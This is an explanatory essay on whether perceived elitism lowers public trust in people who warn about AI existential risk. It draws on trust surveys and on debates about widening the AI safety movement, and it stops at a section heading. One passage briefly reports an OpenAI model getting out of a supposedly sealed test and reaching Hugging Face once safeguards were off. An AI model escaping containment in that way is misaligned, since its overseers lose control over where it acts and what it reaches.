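# Perceived elitism and public trust in people who warn about AI risk

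## How people decide whether to trust an expert's warning

Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. The worst danger they describe is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Critics have often replied by calling the people who give these warnings arrogant, closed to outsiders or convinced of their own moral superiority. Whether the public shares that impression, whether it lowers trust, and whether lower trust makes anyone doubt the danger itself are separate questions.

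Trust matters because most listeners cannot check a warning about AI risk themselves. The warning is about how machines that do not yet exist will behave, and specialists disagree about it, so listeners judge the speaker instead. *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists*, a study of how researchers present themselves online, describes this as a mental shortcut: people use a communicator's apparent trustworthiness to judge how credible and relevant the message is. This is sensible, since a layperson usually has better evidence about whether somebody is honest than about whether a technical argument is sound. But it also allows a messenger effect, in which the person delivering a message changes how people receive it, so a sound warning may fail because people dislike the person giving it.

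### Who the warners are

The people who warn of severe harm from AI include academics, leaders and employees of AI companies, and campaign groups. Two of the academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks with Yann LeCun, who thinks their fears are misplaced. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some employees have since left such companies and criticised them openly. Campaign groups press for laws or for a halt. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and PauseAI organises street protests.

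Much of this activity comes from two communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and its donors funded AI safety research years before most governments took an interest. The rationalists formed around blogs on reasoning, especially LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they developed many of the arguments about AI risk that others now repeat. The two communities overlap in members, funding and vocabulary. Many people who warn about AI risk belong to neither, including Hinton, who came to the subject late, after a career in universities and at Google. But newspaper readers may well see them all as one group.

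### Trusting, believing, supporting and acting

Trusting a person, believing their claims, supporting a policy and acting on it are four different responses, but people often use "public trust" to cover them all. A listener can think Hinton is honest and knowledgeable but wrong about extinction. Someone who accepts the danger may oppose a pause because they think rival countries would ignore it, and someone who would vote for a pause may never write to a legislator. A person who deeply distrusts AI executives may even be quicker to believe that their products are dangerous.

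People can trust scientists' motives without wanting them involved in policy. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024), a report from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 76% of US adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest. Only 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues, and 43% thought scientific experts were usually better than other people at making good policy decisions on those issues. Wanting scientists to have a role in policymaking is also different from supporting a particular law.

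*Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that measured three responses separately: how trustworthy people think scientists are, how far they would rely on scientific guidance in their own choices, and how much they support five environmental policies, including higher carbon taxes. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who trusted scientists more also wanted them more engaged in policymaking. The responses are therefore related, but only loosely, so a loss of trust in a speaker doesn't by itself show that fewer people believe the warning.

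### Warmth and competence

The best-known account of how people judge strangers and groups is the stereotype content model. Susan Fiske and three colleagues introduced it in Fiske (2002), where they argued that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how well a person or group seems to mean towards people like oneself, and competence is how able they seem to do what they intend. People infer competence from a group's status, and they see a group as less warm when it seems to compete with their own.

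On this account, each combination evokes its own emotion. People admire groups that seem both warm and competent, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, and feel contempt for those that seem neither. They envy groups that seem competent but cold, with a mix of respect and resentment. A later review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006), adds that warmth affects people's feelings and behavior more than competence does, because a stranger's intentions matter more for survival than the ability to carry them out. If that is right, an expert whose motives look doubtful gains little by proving how clever they are, and may even do themselves harm, since a capable opponent is more dangerous than an incapable one.

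Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, applied the model to scientists, using online samples of US adults. According to SciComm Bites' *Scientists Are Respected but Not Trusted*, a summary of the paper, one group of respondents listed common jobs, and a different group rated the 42 named most often for warmth and competence. Scientists and researchers were rated competent but cold, as were lawyers, chief executives, engineers and accountants. Teachers, nurses and doctors were rated both warm and competent, as Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists* reported. Fiske told a meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences that people accept that scientists are knowledgeable but doubt their intentions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, people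 suspected scientists of several agendas, including a wish to show superiority.

The job ratings are weaker evidence of distrust than their reputation suggests, because respondents were rating how American society views each job, not giving their own views. When another online group rated climate scientists directly, distrust averaged 2.16 on a five-point scale, which is below the midpoint. According to SciComm Bites, the only suspicion that scored above the midpoint was that climate scientists are after research money.

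"Warmth" combines friendliness and honesty, which people can judge differently. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2022), in *Social evaluations of scientific occupations*, measured them separately in four studies with 1,441 people in the UK and the US. In the British ratings, scientific occupations averaged 5.88 for competence, 5.20 for morality and 4.61 for sociability, all on the same scale. People seem to see scientists as able and fairly decent, but less sociable. Computer scientists and data scientists formed a separate cluster, rated less sociable than other scientists and only average in competence. Those occupations are the closest to what most AI researchers do, so an AI researcher may not get all the respect that people give to "scientists".

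### Measuring trustworthiness

Researchers who study trust in experts mostly use finer scales than warmth and competence. The usual ones are expertise, integrity and benevolence, which *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication* traces to work on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Expertise corresponds to competence in the stereotype content model, and integrity and benevolence together roughly correspond to warmth. Mede and colleagues added openness, meaning a readiness to take feedback, be transparent and consider other views. They did not use an established questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, because it does not measure openness.

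Their scale has twelve questions, about three per dimension. On each, respondents place scientists between two opposite descriptions. The averages below come from Cologna and colleagues, where 5 is the most favourable answer.

| Dimension | Sample item | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (expertise) | very inexpert to very expert | 4.02 |
| Integrity | very dishonest to very honest | 3.58 |
| Benevolence | not concerned about people's well-being to very concerned | 3.55 |
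| Openness | not open to feedback to very open | 3.33 |

The survey covered 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. Overall trust in scientists averaged 3.62 out of 5, and no country's average was low. Among respondents, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research. 57% thought most scientists were honest, 11% thought they were dishonest, and the rest were in the middle. Only 42% believed scientists pay attention to what others think.

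In these scores, as in Fiske and Dupree's, people are surer of what scientists know than of what they want. The levels differ, and the questions explain much of the difference. Cologna and colleagues asked people for their own opinion of scientists alone. Fiske and Dupree compared scientists with other jobs, 42 in all, including nursing, which makes almost any other job seem cold by comparison.

The survey probably overrepresents educated people, because nearly all of it ran online and, in several countries including India and Nigeria, only in English. The scale does not work identically in every language, so detailed country rankings are unreliable. The survey also asked about scientists in general, whereas someone who hears a warning about AI is judging a particular person with a particular employer.

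Survey respondents who saw scientists as a corrupt academic elite, agreeing for instance that they are "only interested in their own advantage", trusted scientists less. This is true almost by definition, since anyone who thinks scientists are out for themselves already distrusts them. Two other results don't fit well with the idea that ordinary people resent the highly educated. People who had been to university trusted scientists about as much as people who hadn't, and those who most favoured hierarchy between social groups trusted scientists less than egalitarians did. The researchers suggest that people who favour hierarchy may trust scientists less because they see universities as weakening it.

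When people describe in their own words what makes an expert trustworthy, they name much the same qualities that the scales measure. In *They never appear on TV*, South Africans and Germans said what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy, and their answers mostly fell under expertise, integrity, benevolence, transparency and dialogue. Several respondents suspected such scientists of pushing a government's agenda. A few gave visibility itself as a reason for distrust, which is a problem for anyone trying to warn the public.

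### How many people think scientists feel superior

Pew has asked Americans whether the phrase "feel superior to others" describes most research scientists well, which is close to the charge of elitism. In October 2024, 47% said that it does, up from 43% in January 2019, and 51% said that it does not, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W158* (2024). Tyson and Kennedy found that 61% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats held this view of scientists, counting people who lean towards either party. The questions published from the October 2025 wave do not include the item, so the 2024 figure is the most recent.

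Many people who think scientists feel superior trust them anyway. Pew asked the same 4,795 people whether scientists feel superior and whether they have confidence in scientists. 47% think scientists feel superior and 76% have confidence in them. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents, or about half of those who think scientists feel superior, must hold both views. Among Republicans, 61% think scientists feel superior, and by the same calculation at least 27% of all Republicans hold both views.

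The belief that scientists feel superior could still lower trust among the rest. Republicans are more likely to hold that belief and they trust scientists less, but partisan dislike could explain both. The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. Between January 2019 and October 2024, confidence in scientists fell from 86% to 76%, while the share of people who thought scientists feel superior rose by four points. By simple arithmetic, that rise could account for less than half of the fall, unless people who already thought scientists feel superior came to mind it more. The share who called research scientists intelligent was 89% in both years, while the share who called them good communicators fell from 54% to 45%.

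Confidence in scientists has since held steady. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, put it at 77% in October 2025, with Democrats at 90% and Republicans at 65%. In the same wave, only 36% of adults expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in business leaders (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 182*, 2026). A professor who warns about AI therefore starts with much more public confidence than a chief executive who gives the same warning, even before people judge whether either one seems arrogant.

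### Three parts of perceived elitism

Perceived elitism is an audience's belief that speakers think themselves better than others. Pew's phrase has the drawback of not distinguishing between people who seem superior in their manner, the company they keep, or their morals, and each of these should damage trust in a different way. None of the three much affects whether listeners see the speaker as an expert. They can find someone who warns about AI insufferable and still believe that person understands the technology.

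Arrogance means appearing overconfident, unwilling to be corrected or disrespectful of other people's views. It should make experts seem less open, and openness is the dimension on which scientists already score lowest around the world. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey, only 28% of Americans described research scientists as closed-minded, far fewer than said that scientists feel superior, so many people apparently see experts as conceited but still able to change their minds. Sounding certain can also make a speaker seem more expert. Finding out which effect is larger takes experiments, such as those on intellectual humility (the awareness that one's knowledge or beliefs may be incomplete or wrong).

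Moral superiority means appearing to claim better values or conduct than the audience has. It probably makes a speaker seem less benevolent, since people who feel looked down on will doubt that the speaker has their interests at heart. Being thought moral, by contrast, helps. An engineer who gives up a large salary at an AI company to speak out may strike one listener as principled and another as a reproach to everyone who stayed. Pew's list of traits has no item for moral superiority. In the closest item, 36% agreed that scientists "don't pay attention to the moral values of society", which is almost the opposite complaint.

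Insularity means talking, hiring, funding and deciding mainly within one closed circle. It should make experts seem less open, but it should hurt their perceived integrity most, because outsiders can't tell whether the members agree because of the evidence or because they share friends and funders. The closest survey item is a statement in the 68-country questionnaire that scientists are "in cahoots with politicians and businesses". But a group of experts can also reassure people. One respondent quoted in *They never appear on TV* wanted to hear from a panel of scientists instead of a single one, because an expert might fool the average person but "you cannot fool your peers".

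## Two views on insularity: widen the movement or guard expert authority

Many people who warn about AI risk admit that their community is insular, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to bring in parents, workers and people who live near new data centres, and to argue in public for what the community used to seek in private. Others think a popular movement would waste the respect experts still have, and that a broad coalition would soon forget about existential risk. Both camps are reacting to a long period in which advocates deliberately kept quiet.

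### Why early advocates avoided publicity

Early advocates feared that publicity would start the race they wanted to prevent, because anyone who learned how powerful AI might become could decide to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026; "normies" is slang for people outside a subculture) mostly criticises these advocates but concedes that their fear had some basis. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* introduced general readers to existential risk, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

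Most of them also expected the solution to be technical. They regarded government as a dead end and hoped to find a way to make advanced AI safe that its developers would then adopt. For *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* (2024), Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's errors. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, attributed the neglect of policy to rationalists' mistrust of governments and dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, suspected that technical people had convinced themselves that the world most needed the work they enjoyed. A commenter on the post was kinder and thought early rationalists were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed at it or done harm.

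Donors later helped the community gain access to government. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to open a think tank on security and emerging technology. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technical specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research totaled $336 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). This money may have created conflicts of interest, but it also meant officials could hear the case for AI safety from colleagues before most voters had heard it.

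After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments wanted advice, and the community had people ready to give it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this inside strategy with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK institute that tests advanced models, and parts of the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the opportunity had been too small for advocates' ambitions. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), he called the 2023 playbook obsolete.

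Some leading figures had begun to address the public by then. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anybody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. More than 30,000 people signed that year's letter asking for a pause. Interest then faded, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts, but Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept warning. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long treated public persuasion as a distraction. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco.

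### The case for a wider movement

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. Researchers cannot match the industry's money, so he thinks they need allies with other kinds of power, such as voters, workers and customers, or their arguments will lose. He wants the people whom AI already harms at the centre of the movement because he expects them to fight hardest. Transformer's examples include graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by fake sexual images, and it notes that AI safety groups contain few such people.

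One reader of Transformer objected that nobody is "most impacted" by extinction, because it would affect everyone equally. That is true of the danger, but McCoy is talking about who will turn up, and a threat to everyone may not give anyone in particular a reason to march. The March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, in a city with a long history of large demonstrations.

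Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make online content about AI safety, says that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the public's response to the AI safety community is mostly "Who are you guys?" Singh grew up in India and doubts that people who have never asked what he needs will find a solution that benefits him. He also complains that people in the field demand proof before they try anything. He says they have never seriously tried to diversify, so nobody has figures showing that diversity would help to pass regulation, and they then treat the lack of figures as a reason not to try.

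John Sherman worked in television for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's *Time* article. He now runs the AI Risk Network. His main concern is existential risk, but he believes "side roads" lead to it, so he wants advocates to approach people who are worried about their children, their jobs or the data centre behind the school. He also wants to recruit ordinary people to raise the subject in their own towns. He says the public now hears from "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". In terms of the stereotype content model, Sherman wants messengers with warmth because the experts already have competence.

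Some evidence favours Sherman's side roads. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of AI messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A 2025 Seismic poll, cited by Transformer, found the same ordering, with existential risk last among the public's worries about AI. These results don't show that people reject the messengers as elitist, because a message can fail on its content whoever delivers it.

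### What the 17 experts said

McLean's interviews are the best-known evidence that the AI safety community itself sees a problem. He asked each expert whether the community had made or was making any big mistakes, and grouped the answers into themes.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
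| Some voices too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Underestimated the public and policy | 3 |

These are minimum figures, because not every theme came up in every conversation. The other nine experts may have agreed that the field was insular, disagreed, or never thought about it. McLean presented the work as his own reading of a loose set of interviews and acknowledged that his question invited criticism. A summary posted under *Big Picture AI Safety Introduction*, his overview of the project, adds that he may have selected an unrepresentative group and that some key organisations were missing.

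Most complaints about insularity were about distance from other experts. Two people said the field had dismissed researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two said that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that AI safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. Only the two who disliked jargon such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe) were clearly thinking about how the community sounds to newcomers. The interviews therefore show that insiders recognised that the field was insular, but they are weak evidence that the public had noticed or minded.

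### Why outsiders cannot see good motives

Richard Ngo, one of the 17, explained how insularity could damage trust even if insiders mean well. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness and accepted that every effective group does some of this. He thought this community did it more than most advocacy groups because its members feel great urgency and doubt that the rest of the world will act in time.

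Outsiders see people's actions but have to guess their motives. They can learn little from stated intentions, because people who want power for themselves also give noble reasons. Ngo concluded that societies sensibly resist anyone who appears to be gathering power, without first establishing whether the cause is good. His examples were criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety and the campaign for open-source AI.

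Ngo's remedy is also narrower than McCoy's. He wanted the community to inform the public openly, and to care less about whether decision-makers already share its fears and more about whether they are competent. He did not ask it to build a mass movement, which would be another way of gathering power. An organisation could follow his advice by publishing its funding and reasoning.

### Objections to the community's culture

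Some critics think the community kept outsiders away on purpose. Elmore told McLean that rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did, and recalled colleagues lamenting that stupid or irrational newcomers were flooding in. Commenters under the Transformer article describe this from the newcomers' side. One wrote that colleagues still treat outsiders as intellectually inferior after they take the courses, volunteer and get hired. Another said that groups make anyone who doubts the predictions of doom feel crazy. The comments are anonymous anecdotes, but they describe arrogance as well as insularity. The two probably reinforce each other, since people who think outsiders have nothing to teach them have little reason to let any in.

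Relations with AI ethics researchers went wrong in a similar way. According to McLean's interviewees, many in AI safety dismissed concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction was "infinitely more important". People working on those harms could easily take this as a claim that the AI safety side had better moral priorities. One commenter replied that ethics researchers had also rebuffed attempts to cooperate, so both sides may be at fault.

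Researchers worried about existential risk have also been criticized for departing from the habits of established science. They built their own intellectual community outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. They shared much of their work only on LessWrong and a related forum, which was quick but meant less peer review and fewer chances for outsiders to find mistakes. Alex Turner, another of McLean's experts, worried about hero worship of a few thinkers, since anyone who defers to them also adopts their mistakes.

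The isolation also limited whom the community reached. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. It also cites Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts in 2022, which suggested that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to philosophical material. If specialists had not absorbed the argument, it is hardly surprising that the public did not know it. The criticism that the community is too theoretical is now dated, though. As one reader of Transformer pointed out, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since demonstrated in experiments some of the problems that early theorists predicted.

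Defenders of the community answer that the public judges it by its loudest members. Leicht points out that few people know the arguments or the history, so a protest or a scandal will shape their impression more than any careful report. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI labs a "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

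This defence works well for a stray remark or an unruly protester, but less well for people who were not on the fringe when they attracted attention. Yudkowsky's essays drew many people into the field, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), says that AI safety benefits from experts whom policymakers respect and from mild but sincere public support for regulation. He thinks an organised movement would endanger both.

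Leicht's main example is the defeat of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down in 2025. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon led the opposition, and senators believed that it reflected what voters really felt. Leicht argues that politicians care about a few thousand campaigners mainly as evidence of wider public opinion. Once politicians learn that donors recruited and trained the campaigners, that evidence loses its value, and opponents can dismiss even spontaneous support as astroturf (a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one). He says Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety funding and discounting advice they could trace to its major funders.

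Leicht also thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a mass movement, because movements rally around fixed demands and useful AI policy keeps changing. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could switch from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see from road deaths whether they were succeeding, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift towards causes with clearer goals and more popular appeal, such as resentment of big technology companies.

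A wider movement could push existential risk aside. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht gave the example of people who fear for their jobs and want companies to stop putting AI agents into workplaces. A law that stopped this would satisfy them but still let companies build and use stronger systems internally, and Leicht thinks the most frightening scenarios begin with those systems. People worried about jobs and people worried about existential risk could march together for a "pause" but want different things from it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would outnumber those who understood it.

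Leicht would rather see narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or young people. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material. In *Seductive Salience* (2026) he goes further and advises people on all sides to keep policies that need precision away from political attention. He cites the AI bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a warning. Safety advocates helped interest both politicians in the subject, and Leicht thinks the resulting proposal is incoherent and has almost no chance of passing.

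He admits that this delays the public's say, and that the thought keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge the result.

### Weak points in Leicht's argument

Leicht's remedies could make the community look more insular. He suggests using political money to persuade politicians to leave certain AI issues alone for a time. If a newspaper reported that donors were paying to keep the subject out of elections, readers would have good reason to think a closed circle was deciding for them. The narrow groups carry a similar risk. Leicht likes them partly because the public would not identify them mainly with AI safety, so a scandal in one would damage the others less. But if safety donors funded them, an investigator could call them front groups, which would be a worse accusation than astroturfing.

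Leicht's claim that movements cannot change their demands is also doubtful. He cites Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, whose supporters did not follow the UK Independence Party to another issue after the 2016 referendum. But Nigel Farage, that party's former leader, won about 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election with Reform UK, which drew on much the same base and campaigned heavily on immigration. Supporters may accept a new demand if they trust the person making it and dislike the same opponents. Leicht could fairly reply that such a movement is still a bad way to influence technical policy.

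Advocates can have private access without using careful, moderate language, though Leicht tends to treat the two as a package. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that policy organisations have worried so much about respectability that most lawmakers have never heard the basic case about extinction. ControlAI, a campaign group whose strategy Alfour devised, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on the danger in plain terms, and 112 of them gave their support. That support may be shallow, since signing a statement is easy for a politician. Still, it suggests that advocates can speak bluntly about extinction to people in power and keep their attention, even without a mass movement.

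### Where the two views differ on the facts

Much of the dispute is about whether mild public support can move lawmakers without organisation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Federal policy nevertheless kept removing barriers for the industry. McCoy would call that proof that unorganised opinion is powerless. Leicht can point to the vote on state AI laws, in which public feeling swayed the Senate. Both may be right, because people can block a bill they all dislike without agreeing on what a law should contain, as they would have to do to pass one.

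The two sides also disagree about how politicians will respond to organised support. Leicht expects them to discount it once they know who paid for it, while McCoy expects them to consider how many votes it represents. Leicht's example doesn't show who is right. PauseAI campaigned against the ban on state laws, and by his account it escaped criticism only because its role was so small compared with Bannon's.

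Nobody has shown whether worry about jobs or children leads people to worry about existential risk or displaces that worry. The message test measured what would mobilise people but did not track which laws they later supported. Its results fit both Sherman's view that these worries can lead people to existential risk and Leicht's fear that they will displace it. A useful study would recruit people through their concern about jobs and ask them months later whether they support a law that restricts only internal AI development.

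They also disagree about whether the public can tell one group from another. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if audiences see the two as separate, but Leicht doubts that audiences will do so when the same donors fund both. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful. She cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but brought so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups won policy changes. She also warns that violence can taint a whole movement, a danger that became more real in April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house.

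Finally, Leicht thinks private persuasion can still work. He told ChinaTalk that senior US officials had become seriously worried about AI in 2026, without a mass movement, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. But they became this worried only after a demonstration, despite years of expert warnings. If officials respond mainly to events, the experts' standing and the size of the movement may matter less than both sides think, except in determining whose proposals are ready when the next event comes.

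## The view that suspect motives matter more than manner

McCoy and Leicht disagree about who should speak for AI safety, but both assume that people would listen to the right messenger. Some critics instead think audiences distrust people who warn about AI because of what those people stand to gain, so a humbler tone would change little. Research on other experts gives this view some support. Fiske and Dupree's respondents suspected climate scientists mainly of seeking research money.

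However, critics disagree about what people who warn about AI risk gain from it. Some think the warnings advertise AI, others think the people giving them want laws that would hold back competitors, and others think the safety movement depends too heavily on AI companies to oppose them. These accusations rest on different evidence and sometimes conflict. For example, a warning that helps Anthropic sell its products is unlikely to also be part of a plot to stop those products.

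### Warnings as advertising

*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the charge that warnings about AI are advertising returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives an economic argument for the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so companies have to convince investors that the technology will be powerful enough to repay them. Serazio argues that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and that such a machine could surely handle office email too. He accepts that the danger may be real, but argues that even a true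 warning can sell the product, "intentional or not". When he wrote, both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering share offerings worth about a trillion dollars.

The British science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball objects that journalists treated a job at an AI company as proof of expertise and never asked Hubinger where the number came from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that calling those inventions too dangerous flatters the inventors. If he is right, the warners gain prestige as well as money, and listeners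 who find them arrogant are noticing something about their motives.

Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what the chief executives believe, but finds their timing suspicious because they spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines. Ball gives an example of how frightening language can shift blame. An OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models, and much of the press reported that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Readers who pictured a rebellious machine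 were less likely to ask about the company's security.

The history of the warnings counts against the idea that companies invented them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings, as Ball acknowledges. Companies can still exploit an argument they didn't invent. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, which is slight further evidence that the warnings weren't advertising. But shares can fall over a few days for many reasons, and the offerings Serazio had in mind were still to come.

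Some people who warn about AI risk have also given up money or been willing to. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of what his family owned. OpenAI later let him keep them. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. These cases are good evidence against the charge for the people involved, but not for chief executives, who kept their companies and their shares.

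The charge especially harms executives because it undermines what would normally be their best evidence of honesty. When a manufacturer admits that its product is dangerous, people tend to believe it, since the admission should hurt sales. But anyone who accepts Serazio's argument will think the admission helps sales. An AI executive can't earn that person's trust by being frank about the danger, however politely, and would have to give something up instead.

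### Warnings as a way to get favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the state to write rules that suit it. Some people suspect AI companies of using fear to do this. If warnings persuade lawmakers to require safety tests and incident reports, leading companies gain protection from newcomers, because a large company can absorb the fixed costs and a start-up may not be able to.

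In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The newspaper also reports that super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

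Anthropic tries to shape the law. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that in 2024 the company tentatively supported an amended California bill on advanced AI, which the governor vetoed, and that it has since endorsed other state laws. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours regulation. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the industry's main super PAC would probably not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for those laws.

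A company can want regulation without wanting to hurt its competitors, so the content of the laws matters. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored one of the best-known AI laws, which requires major developers to report dangerous incidents to the state (Fortune, 2026). A rule for major developers applies to Anthropic but not to the small start-ups that regulatory capture is supposed to hurt. Anthropic has said that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny. Compliance may still cost Anthropic less than it costs its rivals, if it already does much of what a law requires.

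The list of people who oppose these laws is also evidence against a general theory of regulatory capture. If safety rules protected every established company, OpenAI and Meta should be spending money to get them passed. Instead, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the super PAC that fights them. Critics can still argue that the rules help Anthropic in particular, but they would need to show which provisions do so.

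The accusers have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, is another of that super PAC's founders, and Sacks has started his own. Investors who would profit from light regulation have an obvious reason to call people who support stricter regulation self-interested. They could still be right about Anthropic, just as the danger could be real even though Amodei owns shares. But a voter who judges only by motive has no reason to prefer one side over the other.

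### The safety movement's ties to AI companies

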